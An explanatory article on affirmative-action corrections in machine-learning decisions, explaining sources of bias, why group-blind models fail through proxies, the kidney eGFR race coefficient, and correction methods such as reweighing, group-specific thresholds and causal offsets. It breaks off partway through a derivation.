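# Affirmative-Action Corrections in Machine-Learning Decisions: Using Group Membership to Offset Biased Data

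## What the correction is and where the bias comes from

An affirmative-action correction in machine learning deliberately uses group membership, such as race or sex, to offset bias that a decision system has learned from its data. The question of whether to use one arises in admissions, lending, hiring and medicine, wherever an organisation trains software on records of its past decisions. The more familiar remedy is to withhold the group label from the software. Much of the case for corrections rests on the shortcomings of that remedy.

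Suppose a university wants software to do the first sort of its applications and has ten years of old files for it to learn from. Each file holds *features*, the facts the admissions committee had: school grades, test results, a rating of the teacher's letter, a postcode. Each file also holds a *label*, the recorded outcome the software should predict, here "admitted" or "rejected". A learning program searches for the pattern of features that best reproduces the labels, and the result is a *classifier*. The classifier gives each new applicant a *score*. A score of 0.72 means that about 72% of past applicants with similar files were admitted. The university then sets a *cutoff*, say 0.6, and interviews everyone above it.

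*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) describes a real model of this kind. The researchers ranked 2,650 applications by predicted probability of admission and put the first 1,509 in the top pool, to match the size of the pool that an SAT-based sort had produced.

The score estimates what the committee would have decided about an applicant. The training procedure does not test whether the committee was right.

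### Four sources of a gap

Say the classifier picks 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. These percentages are the groups' selection rates. Race is the protected attribute here, meaning that law or ethics restricts basing decisions on it. The ten-point gap could have several sources at once. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn that separating them can be "enormously difficult", but think it is necessary because the right remedy depends on the source.

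The committee may have been unfair. Labels have *label bias* when they are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that every person has a correct label, but that a biased decision-maker who is trying to be accurate changes some of these labels, and the data contain only the labels that result.

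*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes an early case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff wrote a program to screen applicants and adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. The program reproduced the panel's prejudice without adding to it, giving women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview solely because of their sex or ethnicity.

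A correction for label bias tries to recover the decisions that an unbiased committee would have made on the same files. This requires an estimate of how biased the actual committee was, which the admissions record does not contain. Jiang and Nachum obtain the estimate by assuming that the correct labels would satisfy a fairness condition chosen in advance, such as equal selection rates. Anyone who thinks the groups really differ will dispute that assumption.

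An admissions committee can be fair and still rely on biased information about applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose racial bias leads them to write weaker letters of recommendation. This is *measurement bias*, in which a feature understates one group's ability. If teachers habitually rate Black pupils one point too low in their letters, a 7 for a Black pupil means what an 8 means for other pupils, and a correction adds the point back. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that only a model that uses race can do this, because only such a model can detect that students from one group earn better college grades than their letters would suggest. Their argument requires a trustworthy label, in this case college grades. If the same model is trained on the committee's past decisions instead, and the committee was also prejudiced, the model will learn that prejudice as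 readily as it learns about the letters, so giving it access to race is not enough to correct the bias.

Using college grades as the label creates another problem, because rejected applicants have none. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes admissions models that learn from the successful applicants of past years to predict standing at graduation. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a parole example with the same gap, in which the actuary has records only for prisoners whom a board released. If a committee used to admit Black applicants only when they were outstanding, the data don't include how ordinary Black applicants perform. A correction would then adjust an estimate based on a small or unrepresentative sample. It is hard to know in advance whether to raise or lower that estimate, and admitting some people whose prospects are uncertain may be the only way to find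 out.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing records and false labels on seven public datasets. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records barely changed the gap between groups in most of the datasets, while flipping labels changed it a great deal. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were flipped, leaving the group out of training altogether usually made the gap no worse, and often made it smaller. But the researchers removed records at random, and a committee does not reject people at random, so the finding applies more to groups with few records than to records missing because of selection.

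Finally, the gap may reflect real differences in preparation. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if some groups have worse-funded schools, their application files may be weaker on average. The labels and features can then both be accurate, and the model may predict college grades well. A correction in this case compensates for a disadvantage that arose before the student applied, rather than fixing an error in the data, and it may worsen outcomes the university cares about, such as first-year grades. Someone can consistently accept corrections for prejudiced committees and reject this one, and much of the disagreement about corrections arises because people have different sources of the gap in mind.

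### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A model is *group-blind* if it does not receive the protected attribute when it makes a decision. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses a small causal graph of a bank's lending as its toy example, and this graph makes it easy to see what blindness does and does not achieve. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to cause the second, and a path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way along it.

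- Race → Loan is the *direct path*: the bank treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race.
- Race → Postcode → Loan is an *indirect path*. Race affects where people live, and the bank marks down certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining.
- Race → Income → Loan is indirect too, but Zhang and colleagues count it as explainable, on the ground that a bank may reasonably refuse a loan to someone whose income is too low.

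They then attach probabilities to the arrows and compute how much influence travels along each path. Deleting race from the model's inputs cuts the direct path but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, leaves the path through the postcode open. That path can also carry more influence than before, because a classifier trained without race will attribute to the postcode the effect that race had on the old decisions.

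Suppose a bank has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with equal incomes, living in two postcodes, North and South. 80% of the white applicants live in North, and 80% of the Black applicants live in South. In the past, loan officers ignored postcodes but approved 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black ones. Their records therefore show approval rates of 54% in North and 36% in South, and a model trained on them without race would use those rates as its scores. If the bank approved loans at these rates, about 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants would get one, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 11. But banks use cutoffs. With a cutoff of 50%, everyone in North gets a loan and nobody in South does, so 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants are approved. A model trained with race included would do worse at that cutoff, approving every white applicant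 and no Black ones. Deleting race therefore helps here, but it still leaves a gap of 60 points, twice that of the loan officers. It also penalises white residents of South, against whom the officers had no prejudice.

The postcode in this example is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, list names, visual features and languages spoken at home as possible proxies. At St George's the application form had no question about race, and the program used surname and place of birth. Proxies can also be less obvious, since, as Tschantz notes, a model can guess race well by combining features that each look innocuous. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes the general point that if the outcome to be predicted is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently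 accurate model will reproduce the association.

Ceccon and colleagues measured the effect in models that never received the protected attribute. In one dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, they relabelled 20% of the women who did as earning less, then tested the model on unaltered records. Before the change, the model recognised high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. The gap grew to 21 points after it, and to 55 when they relabelled every high-earning woman. Gender was easy to predict from the other features; a second classifier trained to do so scored 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an employment dataset where the features revealed much less about ethnicity (0.68), even flipping every favourable label in the disadvantaged group moved the gap only from 5 points to 9, within the range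 of chance. Accuracy for the advantaged group fell as well, as one would expect if the model cannot tell the groups apart and spreads the false rejections over both.

How badly blindness fails therefore depends on how strong the proxies are. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the proxies too, label bias did less damage, but deleting them also removes useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst as saying that criteria genuinely relevant to a decision often happen to be reliable proxies for group membership as well. A bank that discards everything correlated with race may have little left to help it judge who will repay.

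### What counts as a group-conscious correction

The alternative is to keep the useful features and correct for the bias openly. A *group-conscious correction* deliberately uses the protected attribute to adjust decisions and offset bias in the data. If the university concludes that its old committee's habits depress Black applicants' scores by 0.05, it can add 0.05 to those scores or lower the interview threshold for Black applicants from 0.6 to 0.55.

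Collecting group data to audit a system does not count as a correction, because an audit alone changes no one's score and can be done on a group-blind model. After the St George's affair, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form to make it possible to compare acceptances with applications. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them.

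Outreach also falls outside the definition. A university that visits more schools or waives its application fee changes who applies, but it still judges every applicant with the same classifier and the same cutoff. If the classifier is biased, outreach exposes more applicants to that bias.

Using race only to improve a prediction is the case most easily mistaken for a correction, and the best-documented example comes from American kidney medicine. Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. That rate is hard to measure, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that race entered the formula in 1999, raising every Black patient's estimate by 21%. The race term was meant to make the estimate more accurate,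 not to make up for past unfairness. It was based on studies that found higher creatinine levels in Black patients, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026). The term's defenders attributed those levels to greater average muscle mass, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception.

The race coefficient in the formula for estimating kidney function delayed Black patients' referral for transplants. A patient generally qualifies for referral when the estimate drops to about 20. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that the 2009 version of the formula multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the rest of the formula gives 18 for both. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is 20.9, so that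 patient has to wait until the figure before multiplication falls to about 17.

A national task force recommended a race-free equation in 2021, and the US transplant network banned race-based estimates for its purposes from July 2022. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) is working to extend the race-free equation to decisions about medication. Other fields are moving more slowly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties are giving up race-based tools. But *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, March 2026) reports that dozens of tools still use race.

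The new equation did not restore the years of waiting time that some people had already lost, so the transplant network adopted a group-conscious correction for them. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to look for candidates whose eGFR the old race term kept above 20 and backdate their waiting time. Only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Unlike a university correcting for bias in admissions, the designers could work out the effect of the bias on each person from old laboratory results, because the bias was a published multiplier.

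Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports more than 21,000 of these credits, worth 1.7 years on average, and an associated rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Other patients' chances of a transplant did not fall over the period, though Rohan Khazanchi, one of the study's researchers, cautioned in Oza's article that a growing supply of kidneys may explain that. Receiving a credit also depends on having old laboratory results. Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago received one, while 104 did not because the hospital could not find their results.

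## How a classifier is made to correct for group membership

A designer can build a group-conscious correction into the training data, the model that produces the scores, or the cutoff that turns scores into decisions. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on reducing bias and counts 123 that change the training data, 212 that change how the model learns and 56 that adjust a finished model. Some publications do more than one.

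Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that resampling the records before training, changing the penalty for errors during training and setting different cutoffs for different groups afterwards can in principle all lead to the same decisions. The differences are largely practical. For example, changing the data leaves the training software untouched, and changing the cutoffs works even on a model that an organisation has bought and cannot retrain.

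### Changing the training data

Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied to a university, and the committee admitted 32 of the men (64%) and 16 of the women (32%). The classifier's designer thinks prejudice explains the difference and wants training data without it. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe several ways to produce such data.

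*Relabelling*, which they call "massaging", changes some of the recorded outcomes:

1. Train a provisional classifier on the original records and use it to score the applicants.
2. Sort the 34 rejected women from the highest score down, and the 32 admitted men from the lowest score up.
3. Work out how many labels to change. Switching one woman to "admitted" and one man to "rejected" raises the women's rate by 2 points and lowers the men's by 2, so each pair of changes closes 4 points of the gap. Closing all 32 points takes 8 pairs.
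4. Mark the first 8 women on the list as admitted and the first 8 men as rejected.
5. Train the final classifier on the altered records.

Each group now has 24 admissions, and the total is still 48. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because universities have limited places and banks can make a limited number of loans. They choose borderline cases because changing those labels should reduce accuracy the least.

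Nobody checks whether these particular women deserved a place. The method also assumes that for every woman the committee wrongly rejected, it wrongly admitted a man. If the committee judged the men correctly and was too harsh only on the women, the eight demotions add eight errors to the data.

*Reweighing* leaves the labels alone and makes some records count for more than others. A record from group *s* with label *y* gets the weight

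W(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that do have it. Women make up half of the applicants and the committee admitted 48% of everyone, so admitted women would make up 0.5 × 0.48 = 24% of the records if group and label were unrelated. They make up 16%, so each admitted woman gets a weight of 24/16 = 1.5.

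| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted women | 16 | 24% | 16% | 1.5 | 24 |
| Rejected women | 34 | 26% | 34% | 0.76 | 26 |
| Admitted men | 32 | 24% | 32% | 0.75 | 24 |
| Rejected men | 18 | 26% | 18% | 1.44 | 26 |

During training, a mistake about an admitted woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about an admitted man. For learning programs that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the counts match the last column. They can pick these records at random or, in a variant they call preferential sampling, start with the borderline ones.

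All these methods need the applicants' sex to prepare the data, but the resulting model can make decisions without it. Kamiran and Calders prefer such models because an organisation may be legally accountable for its decisions, and because they find it "contradictory" to use sex openly in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it.

A group-blind model can correct for biased data only through the other features. This can work, as it does for the bank with two postcodes. The bank's records show more approvals in mostly white North only because the loan officers favoured white applicants. After reweighing, both groups have an approval rate of 45% in both postcodes. A model trained without race will then not favour North, because the postcode no longer predicts approval.

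But balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues also note. Suppose the officers had approved everyone with a high income and nobody else, and that 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants had high incomes. Reweighing would again equalise the groups' weighted approval rates, but every high-income record would still be labelled "approved". A group-blind model would therefore still approve exactly those applicants, leaving a 60-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

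In practice, correction often shrinks the gap between groups a great deal. Kamiran and Calders used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. In the records, the share of men who did was 19 percentage points higher than the share of women. One classifier, which compares each person with the seven most similar people in the records, produced a gap of 17.9 points in its predictions. Preferential sampling cut this to 0.1, even though the classifier did not receive sex when it made its predictions. With a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.3 and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the lost accuracy may be an improvement.

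### Changing the model

The designer can also correct the score itself. Suppose the university's model adds up points for grades, test results and the teacher's letter, and then adds a group term *g* for women:

score = grades + tests + letter + g (women only)

If the learning program sets *g*, it picks the value that best reproduces the committee's decisions. If the committee in effect took 5 points off every woman, *g* comes out at about −5, and the model continues the practice. In a group-conscious correction, the designer sets *g* instead. Setting it to 0 gives men and women with the same file the same score. If the designer also has evidence that teachers rate girls one point too low in their letters, and each point in the letter is worth 3 points in the score, *g* should be +3. The designer cannot get this number from the labels, because they also contain the committee's prejudice.

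Letting the program learn *g* and then overwriting it is better than leaving the term out from the start. A model of the bank's decisions that includes race puts the whole gap in the race term, so setting that term to 0 gives every applicant the white applicants' score of 60%. Without the race term, part of the gap would end up in the postcode term, and there would be no single number to overwrite.

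A fixed score offset fits one model of prejudice. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, suppose that a decision-maker first forms an honest impression of an applicant's merit, *m*, then adds a fixed amount *b* if the applicant belongs to the favoured group and subtracts *b* otherwise, and bases the decision on the result, *m* ± *b*. Anyone who knows *b* can reverse this shift and recover *m* exactly.

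Prejudice need not lower every woman's chance by the same amount. A committee might, for example, reject one in four of the women it would have admitted as men, regardless of their files. A woman whose fair chance of admission was 80% would then have a 60% chance, and a woman whose fair chance was 40% would have a 30% chance. Correcting this requires adding 20 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. Multiplying every woman's score by 4/3 would make both corrections, but adding a constant would not.

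Other methods change how the model learns. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) adapts naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. One approach alters the model's probability of a favourable decision. Another trains a separate model for each group and then balances the two. The third treats the unbiased label as hidden and searches for the model that makes the recorded data most probable, alternately estimating the hidden labels and refitting the model to them. All three aim for decisions that are statistically independent of the protected attribute. The methods derive the size of the correction from that aim, without direct evidence of how prejudiced the committee was.

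A designer can get a similar result by changing the penalties for errors. A program that penalizes wrongful rejections and wrongful admissions equally will admit anyone whose probability of deserving a place is above 50%. Suppose it instead penalizes wrongly rejecting a woman 1.5 times as heavily as wrongly admitting her. If her probability is 40%, rejecting her has an expected penalty of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and admitting her has an expected penalty of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The program will therefore admit women whose probability is above 40%. Zeng and colleagues use group-specific penalties to train a model to make the same decisions that different cutoffs for each group would produce.

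### Changing the decision

At the last stage, the designer leaves the scores unchanged and applies a *group-specific threshold*, a cutoff that differs by group. For example, two groups of equal size might have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, but a mean of 60 in group A and 52 in group B. A single cutoff of 65 for both groups is 0.5 standard deviations above A's mean and 1.3 above B's, so it selects about 31% of A and 10% of B.

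To select 20% of each group, the classifier must set each group's cutoff 0.84 standard deviations above that group's mean, at 68.4 for A and 60.4 for B. Compared with the common cutoff of 65, about 108 of every 1,000 applicants in A lose a place, all with scores between 65 and 68.4. About 104 of every 1,000 in B gain one, all with scores between 60.4 and 65.

Lowering the cutoff for group B from 68.4 to 60.4 has the same effect as adding 8 points to every score in group B and applying a cutoff of 68.4 to everyone. With the added points, an applicant from B passes if the original score is above 60.4, because 60.4 plus 8 is 68.4. The two procedures select the same people, so an objection that applies to only one of them must concern how the correction looks or how an organisation explains it.

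In this example, 8 points also equalises the selection rates wherever the university sets the cutoff, because the two bell curves have the same width. If the scores in group B had a standard deviation of 8, selecting half of each group would still require an offset of 8 points, but selecting 20% would require 9.7 points and selecting 5% would require 11.3. An offset that equalises selection rates at a less selective university may therefore be too small at a highly selective one, even with the same applicants.

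Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the two groups' cutoffs when scores are probabilities, and prove that it is the most accurate way to reduce the gap in selection rates to a chosen level. The cutoff for the group with the higher selection rate rises from 0.5 by *t*/2*p*, where *t* sets the strength of the correction and *p* is that group's share of the applicants. The other group's cutoff falls from 0.5 by *t*/2*p*, using its own share. If *t* is 0.04 and the group with the higher selection rate makes up 80% of applicants, its cutoff rises to 0.525 and the smaller group's falls to 0.4. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because each changed decision has more effect on that group's selection rate.

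*Reject-option classification* assumes that bias mostly affects close cases. Kamiran and colleagues reason that a prejudiced committee will still admit an outstanding woman, because subtracting *b* from her score leaves her well above the cutoff. Prejudice changes the outcome only for women who would otherwise have narrowly passed and men who would otherwise have narrowly failed. The method therefore overrides the classifier's decision when the score is close to 0.5. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, it accepts everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone in the band from the favoured group, so a woman with a score of 0.42 gets a place and a man with 0.58 does not. Outside the band, the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 applies.

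With a single classifier, reject-option classification amounts to a cutoff of 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Like any moderate change of cutoffs, it affects only cases near the line. It adds the restriction that both cutoffs move by the same amount, which, by Zeng and colleagues' formula, is the most accurate choice only if the groups are equally large.

Two variants require more than a pair of cutoffs on one score. In the first, Kamiran and colleagues train several classifiers and correct the cases on which the classifiers disagree. The second imitates situation testing, in which investigators send similar applicants from different groups to the same employer and compare the responses. If a woman's score falls in the uncertain band, the program finds the men whose files are most similar to hers and gives her the decision that most of them received. Because she gets no correction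 if most of those men were rejected, this method is more selective, and Kamiran and colleagues expect it to need a wider band to achieve the same overall reduction in the gap.

### Choosing the size of the correction

None of these procedures determines how large the correction should be. The most common target in the methods so far is *demographic parity*, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal selection rates. It is easy to check and needs no information about who deserved to be selected. But it closes the whole gap between the groups, which is right only if the whole gap comes from bias. In the example with means of 60 and 52, suppose biased letters account for 3 of the 8 points and the other 5 reflect real differences in preparation. A 3-point offset corrects for the bias in the letters. If the university keeps the same number of places, the cutoffs become 66.2 and 63.2, and it selects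 about 27% of A and 13% of B. An 8-point offset equalises the rates, but 5 of those points compensate for unequal preparation.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, object to methods that remove the entire gap between groups when other attributes, such as education, explain part of it. Kamiran and colleagues give a formula for separating the two parts. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men apply to study medicine, and the rest apply for computing. Medicine admits 25% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants, while computing admits 55% of men and 45% of women. Overall, the university admits 43% of men and 21% of women, a gap of 22 percentage points.

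The formula finds the explained part of the gap by giving each programme a single admission rate, the average of its rates for men and women. This is 20% for medicine and 50% for computing. At those rates, 38% of men and 26% of women would get in, because women apply more often to medicine, the harder programme to enter. So 12 points of the 22-point gap are explained and 10 are not, which matches the 10-point difference within each programme. Equalising the overall rates would correct for all 22 points, more than twice what the committees' treatment of women seems to warrant.

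The calculation depends on counting choice of programme as a legitimate explanation, which someone who thinks schools steer girls away from computing may not accept. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of such attributes is often debatable and leave it to experts in the field.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) instead compares the classifier's errors across groups. In lending, the label records whether a person repaid. The paper's *equal opportunity* condition requires that people who repay be equally likely to get a loan in every group. A stricter condition, *equalized odds*, also requires that people who default be equally likely to get a loan in every group. Unlike demographic parity, both conditions allow different selection rates if the groups really repay at different rates.

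A separate cutoff for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity. The designer picks a target, say that 70% of good borrowers should get a loan, and finds the cutoff in each group that produces it. Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because a cutoff that equalizes one kind of error usually leaves the other unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cutoffs per group and a lottery for applicants who score between them. The resulting classifier can be no more accurate for any group than for the group whose borrowers are hardest to predict.

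They tested the conditions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. With a single cutoff for all races, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white ones. The single cutoff earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. The cutoffs for equal opportunity lay between those for maximum profit and those for demographic parity, so it was a smaller correction than equalising the selection rates.

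The method relies on the labels, which limits its use against label bias. The committee described earlier admitted 32 of 50 men and 16 of 50 women. A classifier that reproduced these decisions exactly would make no errors in either group, as measured against the labels, so it would satisfy both of Hardt and colleagues' conditions while admitting men at twice the rate of women. Hardt and colleagues present it as an advantage that their conditions always permit a perfect predictor. This is an advantage when the label is something like loan repayment, but when the label is "admitted", a perfect predictor copies the committee's decisions. They also warn that the label may be unreliable or biased, and say that choosing one takes scrutiny specific to the field.

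Even with good labels, one may need to know what causes what, and not only the statistics, to tell what a correction is doing. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language spoken at home, which reveals a person's group but doesn't otherwise help predict whether that person will repay. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment. Scores, outcomes and group membership have exactly the same statistical relationship in both populations, so equalising the errors takes the same adjustment in both. In the first population, the adjustment removes profiling by group. In the second, it shifts a score that was already the best available prediction, which Hardt and colleagues describe as "some sort of affirmative action". They defend the shift on the ground that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged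 group to the lender, who can invest in better predictions.

The most direct way to set the size of the correction is to measure the bias. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating the width of the uncertain band from a dataset free of discrimination, if one exists, or asking an expert to examine borderline decisions. Such evidence is rarely as good as the published multiplier in the kidney formula.

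Designers who lack such evidence often choose a tolerance, such as a gap of at most 5 percentage points between groups' selection rates, and look for the smallest correction that meets it. Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the most accurate correction is used at each level, removing each further point of the gap reduces accuracy by at least as much as removing the one before. This gives a designer who is unsure about the last few points a practical reason to leave them. The reason is weaker if the labels are biased, because accuracy here again means agreement with the labels.

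Tolerances also help when a designer wants to meet several conditions at once. Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal reliability of favourable decisions generally cannot all hold exactly. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, look for group-specific thresholds, with some randomisation, that keep every difference between groups within a chosen limit while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On two standard datasets, one on criminal risk scores and one on incomes, they approximately met all three conditions with few changes and little loss of accuracy.

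### What current toolkits offer

Several of these methods are available as free software. The open-source toolkit AIF360 includes reweighing, which needs the protected attribute only during training, and reject-option classification, which needs it for every new applicant. The Python package Fairlearn, whose version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026 according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, takes a similar range of approaches. The release notes for *v0.12.0* cover two of its tools: ThresholdOptimizer, which finds group-specific thresholds, and CorrelationRemover, which alters the features to remove their linear correlation with the protected attribute. A fixed score offset can be added in one line of code, so it hardly needs a toolkit.

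The software still needs a target, which may be set by default. Lale, a library that provides access to AIF360's reject-option method, by default tries 100 cutoffs and 50 band widths and aims to bring the groups' selection rates within 5 percentage points of each other. A user who keeps that default target is telling the program to close almost the whole gap, whatever caused it.

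## How direct use of group membership can cancel an indirect effect

A target such as equal selection rates determines the size of a correction without any account of how group membership affected the decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues start from such an account in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Suppose group membership lowers a feature the model uses, such as a test score, by a known amount. If the model also receives group membership, it can add the lost points back. Otherwise, the designer has to accept the effect or stop using the feature.

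### Structural equations and interventions

Suppose a university scores applicants partly on an essay test, and the teachers who mark it can see each candidate's name. Four variables describe the situation:

- *A* is group membership, 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one.
- *P* is a proxy, 1 if the applicant has a name that markers associate with Black pupils and 0 otherwise.
- *X* is the mark.
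- *R* is the score the model gives.

There are equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and 75% of the Black applicants and 25% of the white ones have such a name. A *structural equation* states how a variable depends on its direct causes. For the mark it is

X = 70 − 6A − 4P + noise

Markers take 4 points off for the name. Group membership lowers the mark by another 6 points through other routes, such as worse-funded schools. The noise term covers everything else that makes candidates differ, including how well they write. In the equation, changing the name on a script changes the mark, but not the reverse.

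An *intervention*, written do(P = p), sets the proxy to the value p for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the causal graph, this deletes every arrow that points into P. Here it means putting the same kind of name on all the scripts, whoever wrote them. Researchers can run such experiments. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) cites a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children.

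Switching the name on a script lowers the score by 4 points, but candidates who have such a name score 7 points lower on average than those who do not. The gap is larger because 75% of the candidates with such a name are Black, compared with 25% of the others, so half of the other 6-point effect, or 3 points, is added to the 4.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a model as free of *proxy discrimination* if its scores have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the proxy:

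Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The condition is stated for proxies partly because it is hard to say what intervening on someone's race would mean, and no randomised trial could do it. A proxy such as the name on a script is easier to change.

### Cancelling the effect of a proxy

Now let the model use both the mark and the name, with weights that the designer can choose. In general letters, the equations are

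X = aA + bP + noise
R = cP + dX

To find the proxy's total influence, set P to p and substitute the first equation into the second:

R = cp + d(aA + bp + noise) = (c + db)p + d(aA + noise)

Only the first term contains p. The distribution of scores is therefore the same for every p if c + db = 0, which means that c = −db. The model becomes

R = d(X − bP)

In the example, b is −4. If the model gives the mark a weight of 0.5, c is 2, and everyone with such a name gets 2 extra points. The name still lowers their mark by 4, which reduces the model's score by 2 points, and the extra points exactly offset this. Adding 4 marks to their scripts before the model computes its score would have the same result.

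The weight *d* remains free, so the learning program can still set it to the value that best predicts the label. Without access to the name, the model's score is *R* = *dX*, the name's influence on the score is *db*, and the only way to make that influence zero is to set *d* to zero. The university would then lose all the test's information about how well people write.

The exception is when no proxy affects any of the features, in which case Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving the proxies out is enough. If a university had the essays marked anonymously, b would be 0 and there would be nothing to cancel. For cases where names do affect marks, they prove a converse to the derivation. If the proxy's influence is additive and linear, and the score rises or falls steadily with the quantity it is based on, every model free of proxy discrimination must be a function of the corrected mark,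 X − bP.

Estimating *b* by subtracting the average mark for each kind of name from the individual marks would add back 7 points instead of 4, because it would also remove some of the effect of school funding. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against this shortcut when group membership affects both the proxy and the feature, as it does here. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses a related method with a broader aim. It regresses all the features on estimated group membership and keeps the residuals, the part of each feature that the regression does not explain. This reduces the features' linear association with the group, whatever its cause.

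A correction can work even when effects are not additive. If markers took 10% off every script with a certain kind of name, dividing those marks by 0.9 would restore them. Kilbertus explains that the designer must be able to separate the proxy's influence from everything else and neutralise it, a condition the original paper calls *expressibility*. Some equations do not allow this. Kilbertus gives the example of a proxy P that enters the score through sin(e^(X₁P)), where X₁ is another feature, and it is not clear how a separate term for P could cancel that effect. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for a fair model to exist, under its own definition of fairness, and gives an algorithm for constructing the model when it does. Its approach also suits continuous attributes such as age, which have too many values to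 compare pair by pair easily.

### Cancelling the effect of group membership itself

The same method works for the protected attribute. Race lowers Black applicants' average mark by 8 points. Of these, 2 come through names, because Black applicants are 50 percentage points more likely to have a name that lowers the mark by 4 points, and 6 come through other routes. The model gives the mark a weight of 0.5, so its scores for Black applicants are 4 points lower on average. The offset is minus the weight times the effect, −0.5 × −8, so the model should add 4 points for each Black applicant.

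The university may not want to cancel the whole indirect effect. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature a *resolving variable* if group membership influences it in a way that the system's designers accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is an employer who must not discriminate by country of origin but may still require certain language skills, although origin affects which languages a person speaks. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a causal path leads from group membership to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

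Suppose Black applicants have taken one fewer advanced course on average, each course raises the mark by 3 points, and the university regards courses as legitimate preparation. Then 3 of the 8 points run through a resolving variable, which leaves 5 to offset, so the offset falls to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

The derivation resembles the one for names. Let *E* be the number of advanced courses, and give the model a group term *g* and a weight *k* on courses:

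X = −5A + 3E + noise
R = gA + kE + dX

This time the intervention is on E. It gives everyone a number of courses drawn at random from the whole pool of applicants, as if the university had shuffled the course records, so that E no longer depends on race. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

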